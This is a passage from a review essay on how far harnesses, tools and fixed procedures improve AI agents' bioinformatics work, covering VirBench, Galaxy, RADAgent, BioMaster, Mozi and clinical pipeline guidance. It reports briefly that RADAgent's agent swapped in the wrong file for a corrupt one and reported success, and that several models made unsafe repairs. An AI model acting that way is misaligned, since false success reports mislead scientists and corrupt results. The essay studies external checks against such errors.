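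*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic about the same research, follows one query through to a biological conclusion. The query is for Ebola virus sequences collected from people in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014. Each sequence must have at least 15,200 bases and at most 1,900 unknown ones, and must not come from virus grown in a laboratory. There are 266 such records.

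Claude Sonnet 4 received the identical prompt three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences. On average it was 224 records short. VirBench measures how closely the runs agree as

stability = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. For these three runs μ is 42 and σ is about 45.4, which gives a stability of 0.48. An agent that returned five sequences every time would have a perfect stability of 1, although it would miss 98% of the records. With gget virus, stability across the agents was between 0.92 and 1.00.

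Luebbert and her colleagues then used the sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. Viruses collect mutations as they spread, so scientists can build a family tree from the sequences and estimate when the samples last had a common ancestor. The manually retrieved set gave a date of January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which anyone who knew about the outbreak would reject.

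The set of 106 sequences is more worrying because it gave a plausible date of April 2014. It contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. Without the oldest branches of the tree, the common ancestor of the remaining samples appears more recent. An investigator who trusted this result would date the origin about three months too late and look for it in the wrong countries. The file would pass a format check, so catching the mistake requires checking that every affected country appears in the data, and someone has to supply the list of countries.

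The same kind of error can affect treatment decisions. The team used Sonnet 4's retrievals to look for mutations in the parts of the virus where two antibody treatments bind. The first retrieval gave nearly the same results as the manual search. The second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third identified different ones.

A deterministic tool would make such results consistent, but they would still depend on how the tool defines a match. In a search for HIV sequences that contain a protein called "gag polyprotein", the NCBI website returned 274 records and gget virus returned 309. Both searches are repeatable, but the website's is case-sensitive, so it consistently misses relevant records that capitalize the name differently. gget virus can't correct a wrong country or date in the database, and its results can change when laboratories submit old samples.

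### Whether stronger models still need the tool

gget virus raised Sonnet 4's accuracy by at least 73 points and GPT-5.5's by 8. The gain in points was bound to shrink for a model that already answered 91% of queries correctly. Nasri and colleagues call their results "a snapshot in time" and accept that the gap may narrow as agents learn to choose structured tools themselves. Luebbert goes further and can imagine a very near future in which the benefit of such tools approaches zero.

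In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent found gget virus without being told about it and used it to answer a query. The other two runs on that query did not use gget virus, and both gave wrong answers.

The remaining benefit was large for work that needs very high accuracy. With gget virus, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, or from about 30 wrong answers to one. If a study needed ten independent retrievals of this kind, all ten would be right 40% of the time without gget virus and 97% with it. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, so the benefit for current agents may be smaller.

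Even an agent that no longer needs gget virus might do better with it. Luebbert argues that working through a confusing database from scratch each time may remain too slow, too expensive or too hard to audit for routine research. A short command with named filters is easier to check than several hundred lines of new code. The tool also saves a summary of each query's settings, program version and filtering, so another scientist can repeat the query without a language model.

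The comparison favors gget virus because its developers also wrote the benchmark, and the queries rely on the kinds of filters it was built to handle. The correct counts were established manually, which makes this bias less serious than if gget virus had produced them. The results do not show how an agent would perform with a database that has no such program.

### Galaxy's tools against the agents' own code

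Galaxy is a workflow platform with thousands of ready-made tools for many kinds of analysis. *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) compared agents using the platform with agents writing their own code. DeepSeek V4 Pro and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and the Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) attempted each of 160 tasks three times in each condition, for a total of 3,840 runs. All four models used the same harness.

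| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with own code | Approximate difference in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% | 4 of 120 |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% | 3 of 600 |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% | 4 of 1,200 |

Galaxy's advantage averaged about 0.6 points across all tasks. The only visible gap was on WorkflowBench, which Qiu and colleagues built from Galaxy's own workflow repository. Galaxy already has the tools to perform these tasks, so they favour the platform. There are also only ten of them, too few to give the difference much weight.

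The averages could hide differences between models. Ready-made tools might help a weak model but reduce a strong one's flexibility somewhat. The two methods might also fail on different tasks. If so, a laboratory could run an analysis both ways and examine any disagreements more closely.

The experiment tested a loose form of control. An agent in Galaxy still chose which tools to run, in what order, and whether to check their output. It also wrote its own small tools inside the platform in about 30% to 40% of tasks, because the existing ones were not enough. Agents often used different tools for the same analysis and reached the same result, which supports the suspicion that FlowBench's fixed list of tool combinations would reject some sound plans.

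The remaining errors help explain why Galaxy made so little difference. In one task, the agent had to find the outlier among ten sequence files. Most agents failed to identify useful analyses, and they ran the ones they chose in ways that could not reveal the outlier. An agent with a library of reliable tools still has to choose which comparison to make. In VirBench, by contrast, the prompt specifies exactly which records to find, and the agent fails while fetching them.

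### What a record adds when accuracy is equal

Galaxy keeps the steps of an analysis in a history, where a scientist can open each intermediate dataset and see which tool and settings produced it. Qiu and colleagues found the interface very useful for understanding what an agent had done, checking its results and guiding its next steps.

Such a record can improve the results people use, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Suppose 88 of 100 analyses are right and a reviewer rejects only wrong ones. If the reviewer finds 3 of the 12 errors by reading the agent's code, 91% of the accepted analyses will be right. If the record helps the reviewer find 6, the figure rises to 94%. The record helps in this way only if reviewers find more errors with it than without it, and the experiment did not measure that.

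A second laboratory can also rerun the saved steps, change one that looks doubtful and see whether the conclusion survives.

An agent that writes its own code can leave a good record too, if the harness saves every script, program version and intermediate file. Galaxy does this automatically, which matters most in laboratories where nobody has time to read several hundred lines of unfamiliar code.

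### Which controls helped

The controls acted on different steps, and the experiments used different measures, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Control | Where it acts | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools named in the prompt | Choice of method | 23 models | Plans that pass: from 44–57% to near 100% for most models |
| Review for missing steps | Planning | Models in FlowAgent | Completeness up 30.3 points |
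| Retry in the same context | Planning | Models in FlowAgent | Completeness down 23.7 points |
| Answer key with retries | Every subtask | 14 combinations of model and harness | Mean score up 0.09 to 0.13 |
| gget virus | Data retrieval | Six agents | Accuracy: from 16.9–91.3% to 90.0–99.7% |
| Galaxy | Tools for the whole analysis | Average of four models | Accuracy up 0.3 to 3.6 points |

Naming the tools and supplying gget virus helped most because people had already done a difficult part of the work, either choosing the method or writing a program that handles the database's quirks. Galaxy's tools also contain years of such work, but current models can often write equivalent code with standard packages. A laboratory deciding where to add a tool should therefore look for steps that agents identify as necessary but carry out badly.

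gget virus brought weak and strong models much closer together, while retries in OmicsBench helped both by similar amounts. Naming the tools also let cheap models plan as well as expensive ones. The benefit of these controls is thus partly financial, since a laboratory can save its most expensive model for the decisions that tools and instructions don't settle.

Most of these gains did not depend on enforcement. The prompts in FlowBench and VirBench specified which tools to use, but an agent could have ignored them. These gains are therefore better evidence for precise instructions and better tools than for taking choices away from the agent. Even a dependency graph leaves some freedom, because it only requires each step to wait for its inputs. A fixed order is much more restrictive, and GenoMAS's results got worse when its steps had to follow one.

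The case for enforcement is stronger when a fault cannot be fixed. Opus 4.7 did not make unsafe repairs, but several other models did, and a laboratory may change models to save money. A check outside the model would stop the same damaged file every time, whichever model ran the analysis.

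## Systems built around verified steps

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every step of a RADseq analysis from outside the model. RADseq is a cheap way to compare hundreds of animals or plants, because the laboratory sequences only the DNA next to the places where a chosen enzyme cuts. The result is a marker panel, a short list of positions where DNA often differs between individuals. Biologists use such panels to study how populations are related.

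### RADAgent's 16 steps

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the sequencing lanes |
| 1 | Trims adapters and drops reads shorter than 50 bases |
| 2 | Checks for the enzyme's cutting site and trims reads to 120 bases |
| 3 | Renames files and merges samples sequenced in several lanes |
| 4 | Assigns each sample to a population |
| 5 | Aligns the reads to a reference genome |
| 6 | Builds a catalogue of the sequenced positions |
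| 7 | Writes a table of variants for all populations |
| 8 | Removes variants with too little data |
| 9 | Removes variants whose genotype frequencies suggest errors |
| 10 | Removes variants that repeat their neighbours' information |
| 11 | Removes variants that look the same on both DNA strands |
| 12 | Removes variants whose rarer form has a frequency below 10% |
| 13 | Removes variants with too many others nearby |
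| 14 | Keeps variants whose surrounding DNA has a single best match in the genome |
| 15 | Spaces the remaining variants about 10 million bases apart |

Experts fixed the order, programs and settings in advance. Each step is a separate module with its own instructions, permitted tools and expected output. The agent working on a step doesn't see the long logs from earlier steps. An orchestrator starts the modules in turn and moves on only when a step passes. Step 1 works roughly like this:

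```
PRE-CHECK
  stop if the raw files or the trimming program are missing
  delete partial outputs from earlier attempts
  expected = number of files matching 02-raw/*_1.fastq.gz

EXECUTE
  run the trimming script and save its log

VERIFY
  pass only if:
    the number of trimmed samples equals expected
    no output file is empty
    the log contains the program's success message
    every sample has a pass rate of at least 90%
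  the harness then inspects the files itself
  if they are valid, it overrides a report of failure

RECOVER, in this order
  1. repair the fault within the step
  2. run the script again
  3. restart the whole step once from a clean state
  4. call the repair agent, which makes one fix and verifies again

ADVANCE to step 2 only on a pass
```

The pre-check calculates the expected number of samples from the files present. The team's test data had 952 raw files, two for each of 476 crayfish, so trimming has to produce 476 samples. The same module would work unedited for a study of 30 animals. But if one crayfish's files were missing from the folder, the expected number would be 475 and the step would still pass.

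The repair agent can edit a step's scripts but may not change the raw data, the reference genome or the project's sample information. It must choose one kind of fault and make one change, which keeps its repairs easy to audit. The harness also stops a step after 200 tool calls and interrupts an agent that keeps repeating the same call.

### RADAgent's trials

Guo and colleagues ran RADAgent with a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model on a single graphics processor, so the genetic data never left their computer. The system executed 169 steps over 16 runs. In 15 of these steps (9%), the harness found valid files although the agent had not reported success. The agent had reported a failure in nine of the 15, and in the other six it had used up its 200 calls on work that was already complete.

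An ordinary script would not have made those mistakes, so in these cases the harness was correcting a weakness introduced by the language model. Since the steps and settings are fixed, the natural comparison is a workflow engine running the same 16 steps without a model. The agent's contribution would then be its repairs, such as restoring a script's permission to run or rebuilding a missing index. The team did not make this comparison or test an unconstrained agent.

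The paper concludes that RADAgent runs reliably from start to finish, but it doesn't report how many runs produced a panel. A complete run takes 16 steps, so 169 step executions could include at most ten complete runs.

The team also tested the harness's own check by planting six kinds of fault across the 16 steps. The check caught 39 of the 87 faults that applied, or 45%. If each step is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, a finished run would be right 63% of the time with a check that has this catch rate, compared with 44% without a check. Planted faults may be easier or harder to catch than an agent's real mistakes.

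In a test with damaged variant files, the check had a precision of 0.43. The paper doesn't define a positive result, but this probably means that only 9 of the 21 files the check accepted were sound. Comparing files with stored reference outputs caught all 12 that had a valid structure but wrong numbers, but that method works only on data that someone has already analysed correctly.

To test recovery, the team switched off this check and planted five faults. The system recovered from three: an outdated file, a syntax error, and a missing file that had a backup. When a missing file had no backup, the system retried the step five times and ran out of time without calling the repair agent. When a variant file was corrupt, the agent substituted the wrong file and reported success. Switching the check back on might not have prevented this substitution, because the wrong file can still have a valid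 format. Kurjan and Cribbs had seen the same kind of unsafe repair in several models.

### A model that only fills in a form

RADAgent's model still runs the commands. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026), the model mainly interprets the scientist's request, turning it into a structured intent, a short form with fields such as populations, chromosomes and regions of the genome. Validated code then builds the dependency graph from this form, and a workflow engine runs it after the scientist approves the plan.

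Identical intents always give the same analysis, although the code may divide the work differently depending on the amount of data and the available processors. Misunderstandings can therefore arise only in the form. To prevent them, experts write documents called Skills, which give the model facts such as the population code for "British" (GBR) and the location of each gene.

The team tested 150 requests about the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human genomes. An answer counted as correct only if every field was right.

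| Model | No Skills | Vocabulary Skills only | All Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Most of the gain came from two lookup documents, and the smallest model did worse when it also received the other three. The scores without Skills are low partly because the models had to recall exact genome coordinates from memory, which an agent with internet access could have looked up.

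With all the Skills, every model correctly interpreted every request that used official codes or common names. Opus 4.6 correctly interpreted 87% of requests where it had to work out the genes from a topic such as breast cancer susceptibility, but only 57% of those with invalid terms. One such request was about the "HBP gene". If the model reads this as HBB, the gene involved in sickle cell disease, the code will build a repeatable workflow for a gene the scientist may not have meant, and the main protection against this is the approval step.

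Balis and colleagues also ran three requests from start to finish, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model filled in every field correctly, and none of the 220 computing tasks failed. The model's work took less than 15 seconds and cost less than $0.001 per request. For six regions of the genome, the system followed a Skill's instruction to fetch only the relevant part of each file, which cut the download from 21.6 GB to 1.7 GB. An unconstrained agent could follow the same instruction. The experiment measures what the Skills add, but the team did not compare the system with an agent that writes its own workflow.

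### Agents with expert documents

*BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the models more freedom, since the steps don't have to come from a prepared list as GenoMAS's Action Units do. A plan agent consults documents on standard workflows and writes a list of steps. A task agent writes and runs a script for each step, a debug agent repairs scripts that fail, and a check agent compares the output files with the plan before the next step begins.

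BioMaster ran on OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and the team tested it on 49 tasks:

| System | Documents supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| BioMaster | Workflows and tools | 47 |
| Single agent | Workflows and tools, merged | 24 |
| AutoBA | Tools | 13 |
| ChatGPT | None | 12 |

The single agent is the most useful comparison because it had the same information as BioMaster. BioMaster's lead of 23 tasks therefore came from how it organised that information and the work, including its repairs and checks. In a separate test on RNA data, BioMaster finished all five runs with its debug agent, but every run without that agent failed before measuring gene activity.

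Each system had up to five attempts per task, and a task counted as complete if one attempt succeeded. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, an agent that succeeded on 47% of attempts would also complete 96% of the tasks. BioMaster is probably more dependable than that on some analyses, since it finished all 12 steps of a genome analysis in all five runs. In an analysis of gene activity across tissue, it reached the last steps in three of five runs.

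Su and colleagues counted a task as completed if a bioinformatician approved the workflow and the software ran without errors and produced valid, non-empty files. They did not score the accuracy of the results, but for a few representative tasks they compared BioMaster's output with manual analyses and found close agreement. On a map of contacts between parts of the genome, the correlation was above 0.99 for every chromosome. This is good evidence that BioMaster can get such analyses right, but a few chosen tasks can't show how often it does.

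The lead over a single agent may also have shrunk since o1. In figures Nawaz relayed from Kurjan and Cribbs, Claude Code produced more complete pipelines than BioMaster. Outside tests like this are valuable because developers who test their own system choose its tasks, its documents and often the version of the competitor.

### Limits on each agent's tools

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system that restricts which tools each agent can use. Its research agent can't start a docking simulation, a compute-heavy calculation of how a molecule fits a protein, because the harness removes that tool from its list. For longer work, the agents follow prepared graphs of steps, and code checks the data passing between them. For example, a protein structure with missing parts needs repair before docking. At set points the system pauses so that an expert can approve a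 result, correct a setting or go back.

The team compared Mozi with Biomni on 54 classification tasks. With Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, Mozi got 33 right and Biomni 20. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, the scores were 25 and 23. Restrictions alone don't explain well why Mozi's lead was larger with the larger model, since a weaker model should need them at least as much. The two systems also have different tools. The team could have measured the effect of the restrictions directly by running Mozi in its permissive mode, which gives every agent the full set of tools, but the paper reports no such test.

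Mozi also completed three runs that started with a disease name and ended with candidate drugs. During the sepsis run, docking failed for seven of 20 molecules, and the graph let the other 13 continue. All the candidates' scores are computer predictions, so the runs show that the workflow can finish but not that the drugs would work.

Limiting an agent to the right tools doesn't ensure that it uses them correctly. Cao and colleagues found that agents on open-weight models invented parameters, misnamed real ones and repeated failed calls. Two runs with identical inputs could also produce different decisions. These limitations, which the paper itself reports, contradict its abstract's claim that the design has mechanisms to "completely mitigate error accumulation".

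### Pipelines in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have long used stricter control than any of these systems, because a missed variant can change a patient's treatment. *Standards and Guidelines for Validating Next-Generation Sequencing Bioinformatics Pipelines* (Roy, Coldren and colleagues, 2018) is the main American guidance. Under it, a laboratory chooses its programs, versions and settings, locks them, and then tests the whole pipeline on human samples. The test must use the same hardware and software that the laboratory will use for patients. If the laboratory changes even one line of code or the order of the steps, it must revalidate the pipeline to an appropriate degree.

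The guidance also requires checks that agents often lack. Large files can lose data during a transfer without causing an error, so the laboratory must compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Each file must identify the sample, patient, run and laboratory.

More recent guidance keeps the same approach. In *Recommendations for bioinformatics in clinical practice*, Lavrichenko and colleagues (2025) report the consensus of 13 Nordic clinical units. They call for strict version control and for tests of single components, components working together, and the whole pipeline. They recommend testing with both standard reference data and real samples already analysed with a validated method. BMJ's *Best practice recommendations for bioinformatics approaches applied to high-throughput sequencing* (2026), for the UK's National Health Service, covers the full diagnostic pipeline,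 from data quality to interpretation.

Locking a pipeline makes it harder to update. In *The Next-Generation Sequencing Quality Initiative*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Cherney, Diaz and colleagues (2025) say laboratories should lock the entire workflow after validation, but they acknowledge that revalidation takes a lot of resources. Minor updates need less work, since the Association for Molecular Pathology's *Use of In silico Approaches for Next Generation Sequencing Bioinformatic Pipeline Validation* lets laboratories test them with simulated samples. Moving to a new reference genome is much harder, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG, 2025) warns that most laboratories are unlikely to have a validation plan for it.

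An agent that rewrites its pipeline on each run fits this system badly. If a pipeline finds all 59 known variants in a laboratory's test, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the pipeline misses fewer than about 5% of similar variants. That result no longer applies if an agent uses a different alignment program for the next patient. The laboratory can't test the new pipeline on the patient's own sample either, because nobody knows which variants the sample contains.

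The laboratory could instead test the agent over many runs and measure the average accuracy of the pipelines it writes. But the average can be good even if an occasional pipeline is bad, and Roy and colleagues require a qualified professional to approve every component during validation. Corpas and colleagues propose that clinical agents log their decisions so that a laboratory can replay a run exactly. This would help an auditor find out what happened, but replaying an untested pipeline doesn't validate it.

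Even a system like RADAgent would need changes before a clinical laboratory could use it, because the repair agent can rewrite a script during a run. A simpler approach would be for an agent to help write the pipeline, which the laboratory would then freeze, validate and run without the agent. The design by Balis and colleagues is also closer to clinical practice, since a laboratory could validate the code that builds the workflows and have a person confirm each intent.

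Clinical guidance is weaker evidence for procedural control than its strict wording suggests. Roy and colleagues found only 14 suitable studies, whose methods varied widely, and decided their recommendations by majority vote. No trial in their review compared locked pipelines with flexible ones. The practical advantage of a locked pipeline is that a laboratory can measure its accuracy before using it on patients.

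### The costs of control

Someone has to spend time writing the procedures. Su and colleagues usually needed less than 10 minutes to add a well-documented tool to BioMaster and about 30 minutes for a harder one. At those rates, adding the 102 tools in their tests would take roughly 17 to 51 hours. Balis and colleagues would need new Skills and a new workflow generator for each field, which is likely to take much longer. If a procedure takes 40 hours to write and test and saves half an hour per analysis, it takes 80 analyses to recover that time. Writing one therefore makes more sense for a laboratory that runs the same test every day than for a single unusual study.

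Procedures also go out of date. The Skills written by Balis and colleagues give gene positions in GRCh37, an older version of the human reference genome, while the Nordic recommendations call for its successor, hg38. A laboratory that switched would have to replace every coordinate, and any it missed would point to the wrong piece of DNA without causing a format error. Corpas and colleagues warn that agents can make the same mistake by combining tools built for different versions.

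Some data will not fit the procedure. Biologists often use RADseq on species that have no reference genome, but RADAgent needs one from step 5 onwards. In that case the system should stop, which is inconvenient but safe. Corpas and colleagues are more concerned about unsuitable data that run without an error, such as diseased tissue passed to a program trained to recognise cell types in healthy tissue. They want automatic tests for such mismatches, but an expert has to foresee each kind before a harness can test for it.

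Checks can also miss biological errors because they examine only the files. When Su and colleagues tested BioMaster with open-weight models, a script designed for one type of gene identifier received a mixture of gene symbols and human and mouse identifiers. The workflow went through every step, but the gene mapping failed and the final result was unreliable.

Step 9 of RADAgent may have a similar problem. It uses a Hardy–Weinberg test, which compares genotype frequencies with those expected under random mating, and removes variants with a p-value below 0.001. The paper's sample counts suggest that the test is run on each population separately. One population has two crayfish and two others have five. In an exact test, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.33 with two animals and 0.05 with five, so the test can't remove any variant based on those populations. The step would still produce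 a complete file and pass. A minimum sample size in the pre-check would reveal the problem, but an expert would have to think to include one.
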